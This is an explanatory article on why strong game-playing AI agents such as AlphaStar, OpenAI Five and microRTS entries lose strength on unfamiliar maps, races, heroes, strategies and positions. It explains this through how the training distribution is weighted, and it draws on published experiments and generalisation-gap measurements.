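# Why strong game-playing AI fails on unfamiliar maps, races and positions

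## Game-playing agents and the situations they are trained on

AlphaStar is a program that DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, raise armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. In 2019 it played anonymously on four maps of the game's public ladder and earned a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. The ladder had seven maps at the time, but the selection had changed a few weeks earlier. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that they did not retrain the agent after the change and used only the four maps that the old and new selections shared.

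A game-playing agent is a program that observes a game and chooses its own moves. The best agents beat expert players, but many of them play badly when the map, the character, the opponent's plan or the type of position differs from those in their training. This happens mostly because of how they learn.

### How the agents choose their moves

AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then by playing other agents. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, plays the board game Go by combining neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves. KataGo, an open-source Go program built by David Wu, has the same general design and learns without human games. OpenAI Five is a neural network that controls all five characters ("heroes") of a team in the video game Dota 2. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

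All four have a policy, the part of an agent that chooses actions based on what it observes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. Seven or eight times a second, OpenAI Five's network takes in about 16,000 numbers describing the game, assigns probabilities to thousands of possible actions, and selects one at random according to those probabilities.

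The value estimate is the agent's learned prediction of how the game will end, often given as a probability of winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's value network memorised results when it was first trained on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well by recognising the game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions held back for testing. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game that AlphaGo's policy played against itself. Training on these stopped the memorising, and the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. However, the new test positions came from the same kind of game as the training positions, so the small difference between the errors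 doesn't show how the network would judge a position that such games never produce.

Tree search means choosing a move by exploring possible continuations, using the rules of the game or a model of them. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can follow every line. AlphaGo narrows the search by using its policy to select promising moves and its value estimate in place of searching the rest of the game. KataGo works in much the same way, and Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the search plays better than the network alone. Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which concentrates on promising moves and averages the results of the continuations explored after each one.

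AlphaStar and OpenAI Five don't search during play as KataGo does, but choose actions directly from their policies. Vinyals and colleagues use AlphaStar's value estimate only during training. A misjudged position can therefore mislead KataGo during a game, whereas in AlphaStar it affects what the policy learns beforehand.

Self-play is training in which an agent learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's policy learns from these games to imitate the result of the tree search, and its value estimate learns to predict who won. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Berner and colleagues included the older versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to handle a wide range of opponents because a narrow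 set of tricks is enough to beat its immediate predecessor. OpenAI put the total amount of play at about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months of real time.

### What the training rewards

Forty-five thousand years sounds like enough to meet everything, but what counts is how the experience is spread. The training distribution is the range of maps, races, opponents and positions that an agent meets in training, together with how often each occurs. If *s* stands for a situation, *p(s)* for its share of the training games and *w(s)* for the agent's win rate in it, then average performance is

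J = Σ p(s) × w(s)

where the sum runs over all situations and the shares add up to 1. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, with total reward in place of win rate. They use the word "context" for whatever fixes the version of the game, such as the random seed that generates a level, and they set the probability of every context outside the training set to zero.

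Training uses games drawn from *p* to adjust the network so that J rises. A situation with *p(s)* = 0 supplies no games and so no adjustments, and its term in the sum is zero however often the agent would win there. Two policies that behave identically in every training situation but differently elsewhere therefore have the same J, and nothing in the procedure favours the one that plays better elsewhere.

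Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games on each of the four maps it trained on and 40% on each of three new ones. If every map comes up equally often, its average is 90% on the training maps and (4 × 90 + 3 × 40) / 7, or about 69%, on all seven. Someone who knew only the first average could not predict the second. If further training raises the win rate to 91% on the old maps and, as a side effect, lowers it to 10% on the new ones, the agent has improved by a point on the maps used to measure its training, but its average over all seven has fallen to about 56%.

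Training rewards good play in rare situations only slightly more than in situations that never occur in training. If a situation occurs in one training game in ten thousand, turning certain defeat into certain victory there raises J by a hundredth of a percentage point. Almost any small improvement in ordinary play raises it by more.

The formula is slightly simplified. An agent playing its own copy wins half the time by symmetry, so improvement raises its win rate only against other opponents, and OpenAI Five's reward also counted things like collecting resources. Neither detail gives any weight to a situation that never occurs in training, and neither does reweighting the situations that do occur. AlphaStar's league training, which sets an agent against a growing population of opponents, gives the agent extra games against those it tends to lose to, but an opponent unlike any in the population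 still makes up none of the training games.

An agent may still play well in situations it was not trained on. One network handles every situation, so what it learns about defending a ramp on four maps may help on a fifth. Whether it does depends on what the maps have in common and what the network learned from them. Kirk and colleagues point out that, without some assumption about shared structure, it is easy to design cases where good performance on new contexts is impossible. The argument from zero weight is that training does not check for good play outside the training distribution, so any such play is a by-product. This is a weaker claim than "agents cannot generalise", but I think it is more useful.

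### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trains on and those it is tested on. In games it comes in four main kinds, and a single match can contain several.

The map or level may change while the rules stay the same. AlphaStar can observe a new map, since its inputs include the height of the terrain and which areas units can cross, but it has not practiced responding to that particular layout. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) presents StarWM, a model that predicts what a player will observe after a given action, and evaluates it, without retraining, on an unseen map called Flat128. StarWM stayed ahead of the alternatives on most measures. However, the test also used an opponent from outside the training data, so it cannot separate the effect of the map from that of the opponent. StarWM could also have led the comparison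 even if its own performance dropped considerably.

Changing the race or hero changes what the player can do. StarCraft II has three races with different units and buildings, and DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each. An earlier version of AlphaStar, which won ten games against two professionals in December 2018, played only as and against one race, on one map. OpenAI Five supported 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Berner and colleagues found that expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%, though they caution that the slowdown could grow later in training. The difficulty of learning more heroes therefore does not clearly explain why the pool was kept small.

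Opponents can bring an unfamiliar strategy to a familiar map with familiar characters. This is harder to notice, because the agent has to infer the plan from the little it sees of the other side. An average win rate can also easily hide the weakness. After the match with the champions, OpenAI opened its agent to the public for four days, partly to find out whether creative play could exploit it consistently. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and its 42 losses were to 29 different teams. A strategy that beat it every time could still fit that record if it was used in fewer than six of every thousand games.

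Finally, training may never have reached the position itself, even though the board, rules and opponent are all familiar. This is likely in self-play because the agent's own choices determine which positions it practises. As it improves, it stops making certain mistakes, and the positions that follow from them drop out of its training. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, deliberately added some of these positions back. About 5% of KataGo's games branch early into a highly unusual opening, and in 2.5% of positions the program tries an alternative move so that it learns how to answer it. Wu also varied the board size and rules. He expected these measures to have little effect on overall strength and wanted them mainly so that KataGo could analyse human amateurs' games. The formula would predict this small effect, since positions that strong players avoid hardly count in a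 contest between strong players.

Even that variety had limits. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo's author writes that self-play on ordinary games makes a program very good at ordinary games, and describes a Go problem on which modern programs all failed. To find out whether a program could master it, he took an already strong network and trained it for a week on that one problem. In terms of the formula, this shifted weight to positions that had lacked it.

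### Harder, or merely different

An agent may score lower after a shift only because the new task is harder. If a racing game doubles the speed of every car, people will crash more often too, so an agent's extra crashes do not by themselves show a flaw in the agent. Kirk and colleagues warn that a test set may also happen to be easier than the training set, in which case an unchanged score can hide poor generalisation. For example, an agent might keep its 90% score on new maps only because its opponents there are weaker.

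An agent is brittle if its performance falls when a task changes without becoming harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with variations of old Atari games that should leave human scores the same or better. In one, the player has to get a chicken across a motorway on which all the cars have stopped, which is trivial for a person. If an agent that crossed safely through moving traffic does worse here, it probably learned a rule that depended on the traffic moving, since the task is no harder. To check that the variations were no harder for people, the researchers recruited 128 participants for 15 games, with one variation of each.

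Two-player games partly control for the difficulty of a new map, because the map is usually new to both sides. If the agent's win rate then falls against equally strong opponents, the map's difficulty is a less likely explanation. However, a human opponent may have practised on the map for weeks, and some maps favour one race over another. A cleaner check is to train a second copy of the agent on the new map. If that copy reaches the old win rate, the method can handle the map, and the original agent lacked experience of it.

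## Unfamiliar maps and levels

A map in a strategy game determines where each player starts, how far apart the bases are, which routes armies can take and where there is room to build. People can see much of this at a glance, but a neural network receives the map as a grid of numbers and has to learn from experience what those numbers mean for its choices.

### What a map is to a network

AlphaStar's grid has 128 by 128 cells and several layers. Vinyals and colleagues list layers for ground height, the areas that units can cross and the areas that players can build on, as well as layers that change during the game, such as one showing which cells are in view. A separate list gives the positions of units and buildings. To place a building, the agent picks a point on a finer grid of 256 by 256.

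Suppose that on every training map, a good player puts an early building at the top of the ramp into the base. A policy can learn to find the ramp from the height layer, or it can memorise the few points where those maps have ramps. Both methods put the building in the same place throughout training, so they have the same average performance J. On a new map, though, the memorised points may be on a cliff or in the open.

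The design of a network affects how easily it picks up the second habit. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) compared different designs in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*. All of them scan the screen with small filters that respond to a pattern, such as an enemy, wherever it appears. In the ordinary design, the next layer has a separate weight for each filter at each place on the screen, so it can learn a reaction to an enemy in the top left that doesn't carry over to the bottom right. The alternative averages each filter's response over the whole screen and passes on just 64 numbers. This prevents the network from memorising places, but it also discards the enemy's location, which is a serious handicap in most games. The averaging design did better than the others on some new levels and worse on others.

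An agent can also come to depend on the starting position it trained from. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent for microRTS, a simplified strategy game for research in which players gather resources, build bases and train soldiers. The agent always started in the top left corner of one map, so it never learned to play from the opposite corner, where players in the game's annual competition can also start. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) used an agent of this type for comparison, and it still had a fixed starting position, whereas the programs that *InnateCoder*'s own method writes can play from both.

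A policy's reliance on short distances is harder to see because it shows up in the timing of attacks. On most microRTS maps, a player does well by sending soldiers and spare workers at the enemy as early as possible. Training only on short distances doesn't reward a policy for checking the distance before it attacks.

### AlphaStar on four maps out of seven

The early version of AlphaStar that beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was trained to play only on the map CatalystLE. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the matches as free of "any game restrictions". This is fair for the rules within a single game, but the choice of map and race was restricted.

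The four ladder maps that the later version of AlphaStar already knew were Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Vinyals and colleagues point out that human players also need to accept only four maps, so AlphaStar was not exempt from the ladder's rules. But its maps were selected because it knew them, whereas a human who rules out three maps can usually still play them, perhaps a little worse.

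This record does not show how well AlphaStar would have played on the three new maps. To find out, DeepMind could have entered the same agent on them without further training and compared its win rates, but it reported no such test. In its footnote on the map change, DeepMind treats retraining as the alternative to leaving the new maps out, which suggests that the team did not want to rely on the existing agent there. Repeating the whole training would have taken a lot of computing, since the original run lasted 44 days and used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each of twelve agents. A shorter run starting from the finished agents might have been enough.

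Most of DeepMind's tests of AlphaStar's separate components used only one map, Kairos Junction, and only one race, so they show which components made the agent stronger on a familiar map. A component that made no difference there could still matter on an unfamiliar one.

### A measured case in microRTS

*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which won the microRTS competition in 2023. It was the first winner to have learned by trial and error with neural networks. Nearly all its rivals were scripted, meaning that programmers had written their rules of play by hand.

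Goodfriend trained a base model on the five smallest of the competition's eight public maps. After extra practice against two scripted former winners, CoacAI and Mayari, it won 98% of its games, including about 90% against each of those two. On BWDistantResources32x32, a larger map it had not trained on, it won fewer than 10%. Goodfriend then trained a copy of the model on that map alone, and the copy's win rate rose above 90%.

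This is close to the ideal check, in which a second copy trains on the new map. The network was capable of playing BWDistantResources32x32 well, so most of the original shortfall must have come from a lack of relevant training. The map was also larger than any the base model had trained on, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and layout, and some of the additional training may have improved the copy's play in general. Neither complication comes close to explaining a rise of more than 80 percentage points.

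RAISocketAI was therefore designed so that no map would be unfamiliar to it. It has seven networks and chooses one based on the map and the speed of the computer. Three of the public maps had their own networks. In a benchmark against four scripted programs, it won between 94% and 100% of its games on seven of the eight public maps.

On the eighth and largest map, (4)BloodBath.scmB, the network won 25% of its games. It beat the simplest of the four programs almost every time and lost every game to the other three. The network had trained on this map for 19 of the project's 70 days of GPU time, so the losses were not due to unfamiliarity with the map. Goodfriend attributes them to the length of the games and the number of possible situations. A follow-up agent needed about 3,500 steps per game there, compared with about 925 on the next largest map, and longer games make it harder to learn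 which early decisions led to a win. Rushing, which works on other maps, also seems to be the wrong plan on this one.

Goodfriend trained a model on 16-by-16 maps and then continued its training on the largest map, but after more than 100 million steps there it was winning less than 20% of its games. One explanation in the paper is that the model had learned to gather resources and chase enemies over short distances and could not extend these behaviours to long ones.

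In the competition, RAISocketAI won 72% of its games overall and more than half against each opponent, including NaiveMCTS, a baseline that picks its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The results for individual maps are less useful than they look, because slow computers seem to have made the agent miss turns. On one 8-by-8 map, it won at least 98% of its games in three batches but 5% and 28% in the other two.

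The microRTS AI competition also uses four hidden maps, which the organisers reveal only afterwards. Goodfriend's paper covers the eight public maps, which alone decided the winner. The competition's *General Rules* (2025) still exclude hidden maps from the ranking. The organisers use hidden maps to discourage entrants from writing strategies for particular maps. But they know the maps in advance and want to enter their own programs, so they publish the hidden-map results only for scientific interest. An entrant who wants to win has little reason to spend computing time on maps that don't affect the ranking.

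Goodfriend later built a second agent with one network for each of three map size classes, rather than networks for individual maps. It first imitated games played by Mayari and then learned by trial and error. It matched RAISocketAI's average of 88% in the benchmark and won 99% of its games on BWDistantResources32x32. This is good evidence that one network can learn several maps, but it doesn't show how well the agent would play on new ones, because the training included every map in the test.

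A scripted program can depend less on practice because its author can write it to measure the map. TMA, the scripted program that won in 2024, sets its number of workers and its production priorities partly from the map's size and distances, and it prioritizes ranged soldiers when no path leads to the enemy. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) reports that TMA was the best new entry both on the public maps and on the public and hidden maps combined. Only CoacAI and Mayari, also scripted, placed above it in either ranking. Programs that search from the rules have a similar advantage because they work out the consequences of a move on whatever map they are given.

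### Playing without looking

An agent that depends on a fixed map may hardly need to look at it. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed this with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular set of 14 small battle scenarios in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the other side. In the original version, each scenario always starts with the same soldiers in the same places.

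Ellis and colleagues trained agents that could observe only the time step and the number identifying their own soldier, so they could not see the enemy, their teammates or their own health. They could learn only what to do at each time step. The agents still won as often as agents with normal sight in several of the 14 scenarios, and the method failed to produce a good policy in only four.

This doesn't prove that agents with normal sight ignored what they saw, but a second experiment comes closer. The researchers blanked out every observation and tried to predict normally trained agents' value estimates from the time step alone. The error was between 5% and 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%, so the time step alone roughly predicted how well these agents expected to do.

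SMACv2, the replacement, draws new teams and starting positions for each battle and gives each type of soldier its real sight and attack range. Agents that saw only the clock learned no good policy in any of its scenarios. The leading training methods had come close to perfect scores on the original set, but in SMACv2 they won about half their battles against equal numbers and very few when outnumbered. The old scores partly reflected memorised routines, which explains some of the drop. The new battles are also harder, and even a perfect learner might lose more of them. SMACv2 does not vary the terrain, so it tests new arrangements of soldiers more than new maps.

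### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap puts a number on such dependence. It is an agent's performance on its training levels minus its performance on levels it has never seen:

gap = (average on training levels) − (average on unseen levels)

A gap near zero means that the agent plays new levels about as well as old ones, although it may play both badly.

Balla and colleagues measured both averages for three variants of one learning algorithm, A2C, on four arcade games from the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI). Each agent trained on one or two of a game's five levels and then played all five. GVGAI has run a contest in which entrants get two levels of a game and the organisers keep three hidden. Before this study, even the best entries had done no better on the hidden levels than an agent that acted at random.

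The clearest result comes from Missile Command, where the player shoots down missiles before they reach cities. The missiles always follow the same paths on a given level. The table shows how often the basic variant won, with its training levels in bold.

| Trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | **100%** | 100% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | **100%** | **100%** | 0% | 2% | 100% |
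| Levels 1 and 3 | **100%** | 0% | **100%** | 0% | 100% |

The player always wins level 5 because it has more cities than missiles. Excluding that column, the agent in the middle row has a gap of 99 points. Missile type can explain some of its failures, because levels 1 and 2 contain only red missiles, while later levels add faster blue ones. But it can't explain why the agent in the bottom row, which had practised against both colours, never won on level 2, where all the missiles are red. That level is not too hard, because another agent won there every time after training on it. Balla and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised a sequence of moves.

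In Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and carry it to a door past randomly moving enemies. Agents trained on levels 1 and 5 won 60% to 90% of their games on those levels and none on the other three. Because the enemies move randomly, an agent can't rely on replaying a fixed sequence of moves, but the agents evidently still didn't learn to find a key in a new place.

Balla and colleagues also conclude that training on two levels gives better generalisation than training on one. However, their averages cover all five levels, including those used for training. On levels 3, 4 and 5, which were new to both groups, adding level 2 to the training helped in Seaquest, a submarine game, but not in Aliens, a version of Space Invaders. The three variants' win rate on these levels rose from 11% to 29% in Seaquest and fell from 11% to 10% in Aliens.

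The choice of levels could matter much more. When the second training level in Seaquest was level 4, where the divers the player must rescue appear five times as often, two of the three variants won every test game on all five levels. (These averages leave out one of the three training runs for each of the two variants, in which it learned nothing.) Winning at Seaquest only requires the player to avoid drowning and collisions, so this skill was perhaps easy to carry over. Still, the result shows that training on just two levels can be enough if the agent happens to learn the right thing from them.

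### More levels

With only two levels, the natural next step is to add more until the gap closes. Game designers can't draw thousands of levels by hand, but a program can build a new one from each random seed, a method called procedural generation.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) used procedural generation to build CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on few levels scored high on those levels and much lower on new ones. As the number of training levels grew, test scores rose and the gap narrowed, but slowly. Agents trained on thousands of levels still did better on those levels than on new ones. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement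 Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the method to the sixteen games of Procgen and found the same pattern in most of them, though the number of levels needed varied considerably between games.

The formula for J explains why the curves approach each other. If training draws equally on *n* levels, each level counts for 1/*n* of the average win rate. A habit that raises the win rate by 50 points on only one level therefore adds 50/*n* points to the average, which is 25 points with two levels and 0.005 points with 10,000. A habit that raises the win rate by 50 points on every level adds 50 points however many levels there are. Adding levels therefore makes memorising less worthwhile compared with learning the game. Memorising still helps a little, though, and a large network can store many small habits, which fits how slowly the gap closes.

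Levels made by human designers are a harder test, because each may contain something that no other level has. In 2018 OpenAI held a contest with the Sonic the Hedgehog games, which Nichol, Pfau and colleagues describe in *Gotta Learn Fast*. Agents could train on one set of levels and then had limited practice on each test level, so the contest measured how quickly they could learn a new level after training on others. The prior training helped. However, people who practised on the training levels and then played the test levels for a limited time scored far higher than any of the algorithms in the paper. These people had already spent years learning what spikes, springs and ledges look like, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of broad experience than for the speed of human learning.

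These older experiments used small networks that learned each game from scratch, and their scores do not indicate what the agents of 2026 can do. The relation between training variety and the size of the gap does not depend on those scores.

### What generated levels cannot supply

A generator widens the training distribution, but only to what it can produce. SMACv2 uses the same probabilities for each type of soldier in training and testing, and CoinRun's test levels come from the generator that made its training levels, so a test level can be new in its details but contain only familiar ingredients. Agents can also exploit anything that the generator always does the same way. CoinRun's coin always lay at the end of the level, and agents went wrong when researchers moved it.

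Variety also makes learning harder. Balla and colleagues found that their Zelda agents learned almost nothing when the training levels included one with three types of enemy moving at different speeds. The agents' generalisation gap was close to zero only because they won practically no games on any level. A training programme can avoid this by starting with easy levels and adding difficulty as the agent improves, but someone has to decide what counts as easy. Variety also increases the amount of computation needed, because an agent that sees each level once or twice needs more games in total to become good at any of them.

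Random maps for competitive strategy games also need to be fair. If one player starts with more resources or a safer base, the result is a poor measure of who played better. To avoid this, half of SMACv2's starting arrangements mirror one side's positions onto the other. Mirroring would also work for the terrain of a StarCraft II map, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee sensible routes, room to expand or balance between the three races. Agents trained on maps without these qualities would be learning a game that people don't play.

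### Tests on new maps since 2025

Recent research on strategy games has focused more on new opponents than on new maps. In October 2026, Leenders and colleagues published a comparison of two microRTS agents. They kept six of the twelve test opponents out of training, but played every test game from one starting position on one of the three training maps. The strongest opponent, RAISocketAI, had also trained on that map. StarWM, a StarCraft II model from 2026, was tested on an unseen map and against a new opponent at the same time.

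The 2025 rules of the microRTS AI competition are a first step toward a better test. The first time a program encounters a map, it gets one hour to use in any way, such as playing practice games, and it may save what it learns for later matches. An hour is far less than the two and a half days that training on a single 16-by-16 map took in 2021, but it may be enough on small maps. Goodfriend cites an agent with a different design that learned to beat CoacAI on a 10-by-10 map after 20 minutes of training on one consumer graphics card.

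## Unseen races, heroes and opposing strategies

A player can keep using the same units and abilities on a new map, but not with a new race or hero.

### Races in StarCraft II

StarCraft II has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, and each requires different strategies to play and to play against. There are nine match-ups if each side's choice is counted separately. The version of AlphaStar that played professionals in December 2018 had trained for one of them, Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind chose a single race to save training time and make its internal results less variable.

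The restriction put TLO at a disadvantage because he plays Zerg professionally and had to play Protoss. DeepMind still put his Protoss play at the level of Grandmaster, the ladder's highest league, and he lost 5–0. MaNa, a Protoss specialist, lost by the same score a week later, so his match is the better measure of AlphaStar's strength. Neither match tested AlphaStar against another race. DeepMind said the same training process could work for any race, which turned out to be true, but an agent trained only on Protoss would have had to repeat it.

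For the 2019 ladder games, Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate network for each race. They report each network's rating when it had only imitated human games and again after league training.

| Race | After imitation | After league training |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

A player rated *d* points above another has an estimated Φ(*d* / 568) chance of winning, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Protoss's 440-point lead over Zerg therefore corresponds to winning 78% of games. However, each race's final rating comes from about 30 games, and the same formula implies that chance alone could easily shift it by 130 points, so the Protoss network may not be stronger than the Terran one.

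A 2019 forum post, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, offers an explanation for the weaker Zerg play. Its author, who had watched many breakdowns of the ladder games, argues that good Zerg play depends on scouting the opponent and adapting. AlphaStar's Zerg agents settled instead on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The Protoss and Terran agents therefore never practised against a Zerg player who prepares for a long game, and they did worse against human Zerg players than against the other races.

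This could well happen in a league, where the other agents' habits make up much of each agent's training distribution. The ratings only partly support this explanation, because Zerg was already the lowest-rated race before league training began, and it then gained 2,291 points, more than Terran's 2,101.

DeepMind did not report testing any agent on a race it had not trained on. The best evidence from this kind of test comes from a game with heroes.

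### One hero among twenty

In the one-against-one mode of Honor of Kings, a mobile game, each player controls a single hero and tries to destroy the other side's base. In *Honor of Kings Arena*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned this mode into a research environment with 20 heroes, which makes 400 match-ups. They trained an agent to play the hero Diaochan against the game's own hand-written program, which also played Diaochan. The agent beat this program, which plays at about the level of a human beginner, in 90% of games.

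They then changed only the opposing hero and played 98 games in each match-up. The agent's win rate fell sharply, and against some heroes, such as Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner, it never won. Its win rate also fell sharply when they kept Diaochan as the opponent and gave the agent a different hero.

The second failure occurs because the agent acts by choosing a button, a direction and a target, and the same skill button does something different for each hero. Some of the network's inputs, such as the phases of Luna's normal attack, also describe only one hero. The inputs for Luna would presumably never change in games between two Diaochans, so the network could not learn what they meant.

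The first failure is harder to interpret, because Diaochan may be at a disadvantage against certain heroes, and the hand-written program may play some heroes better than others. However, when Wei and colleagues trained an agent on five of the match-ups, it did better across the tests, so at least part of the original drop came from a lack of practice. They got similar gains from distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the choices of several specialists. Some of the best scores in these tests are less impressive than they look. For example, both methods won nearly every game against Buzhihuowu, which was one of the five heroes in the training.

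### The audience picks the heroes

In August 2018, OpenAI Five supported 18 of Dota 2's roughly 115 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 18. Those 18 heroes allow about 11 million different pairings of two five-hero teams, and the full roster allows about 1.7 billion times as many.

On 5 August, OpenAI Five played a best-of-three match against a team that OpenAI (2018) placed in the 99.95th percentile of players. Four of the five had played professionally. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a game of Dota 2, and OpenAI wanted the agent to make its own choices. In late June, OpenAI had added an output to the network that predicted the probability of winning. To use it for the draft, OpenAI created an artificial opening frame for each of the 11 million pairings of hero lineups, recorded the network's prediction for each, and used a tree search to find the best draft.

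Berner and colleagues trained the network to make these predictions by dividing each game into segments of about 30 seconds. In the last segment, the network was trained to predict 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while in every earlier segment it was trained to match its own prediction at the end of that segment. Over many games, information about results therefore spread from the end of the game to the start.

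After the first draft, the agent's predicted chance of winning was 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. It won that game in under 22 minutes. Its predicted chance of winning the second was 76.2%, and it won in under 25 minutes.

In the third game, the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes and deliberately gave it a bad combination. Before play began, the agent's predicted chance of winning was 2.9%. Its progress during the game raised the prediction to 17%, but it lost after 35 minutes and 47 seconds.

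The agent correctly predicted that it would lose, so its forecasting still worked even though its play could not win the game. Poor play and poor self-assessment are separate faults, and an agent can have either without the other. It isn't clear that the agent played badly in this game, because it had trained with all 18 heroes in randomly drawn teams, and human experts might also have lost with the heroes the audience selected.

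One game also can't show that the 2.9% estimate was accurate. The network learned to make its predictions from self-play, so they estimate its chances against an equally strong opponent. Its real chances were probably better against a human team that had just lost twice.

The predictions also depend on how well the agent can use each hero. Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five put a low value on Earthshaker because it had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities. A low forecast for a team with Earthshaker may therefore have more to do with how poorly the agent plays the hero than with how strong the hero is.

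After August, OpenAI tried to add more heroes. It trained the agent with up to 25 for several weeks, and the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with them (OpenAI, 2019). The agent was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before its match with the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI's possible explanations included a network that was too small and the difficulty of learning a new hero when the agent already plays every other hero in the game well. The final version had 17 heroes, one fewer than before, because OpenAI removed Lich after a game update changed that hero's abilities.

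This trial helps explain why the pool stayed small. Extra heroes had slowed early training only a little, but the trouble with 25 heroes appeared at a much higher skill level.

### A new rule before The International

Later in August 2018, OpenAI Five played two exhibition games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship, under a courier rule that was new to it. A courier is a unit that carries items across the map to heroes. Until then, each of the agent's heroes had had its own courier, which enemies could not kill. The agent had developed an aggressive style that relied on these couriers for a steady supply of healing items, which let its heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The standard rules gave each team a single courier, which enemies could kill.

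OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), published on 23 August, states that training with a single courier began six days earlier. Berner and colleagues date the change to 18 August. The first game took place on 22 August, so the agent had only four or five days to adjust to the rule.

It lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, after about 51 minutes. The next day it lost to a team of Chinese stars after 45 minutes. OpenAI said the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had expected the new rule to weaken the agent temporarily, but did not believe the rule caused the losses. The company blamed insufficient training, bugs and the parts of the system that still followed hand-written scripts.

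The two games can't settle the question, because too much else had changed. The opponents were much stronger than those of 5 August, and a third party had chosen the heroes. Berner and colleagues also admit the team hurriedly adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, in the last few days. OpenAI could have isolated the courier's effect by playing the same agent against similar teams under both rules, but it reported no such comparison.

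Some evidence supports OpenAI's view. Berner and colleagues write that early versions of the agent won quickly if they got ahead but could not recover if they fell behind, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. The two defeats fit this pattern, and this weakness would have been a problem under either rule. The agent that beat the world champions in April 2019 also played with a single courier, after eight times as much training computation. A policy can evidently learn the rule, but the later win doesn't show how well the August version had learned it in less than a week.

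### Rigid play in StarCraft II

MaNa beat AlphaStar in a livestreamed rematch on 24 January 2019. He faced a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do, whereas the agents that had beaten him in December could observe everything in their units' sight at once. The prototype had trained for seven days, half as long as those agents.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) attributes MaNa's win to harassment, repeated small attacks that distract an opponent and damage its economy. The prototype failed to manage its units sensibly in response, and MaNa exploited this until he won.

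Korzekwa considers three possible causes and thinks the camera and the short training mattered most. The prototype seemed less able than its predecessors to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype, and they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. The third possibility is that all the agents had the same weakness and MaNa needed a few games to find it. He had little opportunity in December, when he faced a different agent in each of the five games.

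DeepMind's figures don't rule out a shared weakness. DeepMind reported that the camera version was almost as strong as the original and rated it above 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, well above its estimates for both professionals. But that rating came from games within the league. If no agent in the league had learned to harass as MaNa did, a failure to deal with harassment would not have lowered the rating. One game is too little to prove the rating wrong, but it shows a way to lose that the rating could not capture.

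People who met AlphaStar on the ladder later in 2019 reported similar behaviour. Its accounts were anonymous, but players worked out which ones were probably AlphaStar, partly because they never used the shortcuts people use to select groups of units. According to Korzekwa, the suspected agents sometimes trapped themselves in their own base with buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that weren't working. In one game the forum post describes, AlphaStar had enclosed newly built Terran units with its own factories. It could have freed them by lifting a factory off the ground, but it destroyed one instead and started to rebuild it before the units could get out.

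The post's author also found that AlphaStar used only a few strategies with each race and hardly reacted to its opponents. The author attributes this to a lack of causal reasoning, meaning that the agent doesn't predict how an opponent might answer a move. Its responses come from training, in which agents with a good answer to a strategy replace those without one. If no opponent in the league uses a strategy, training never selects an answer to it.

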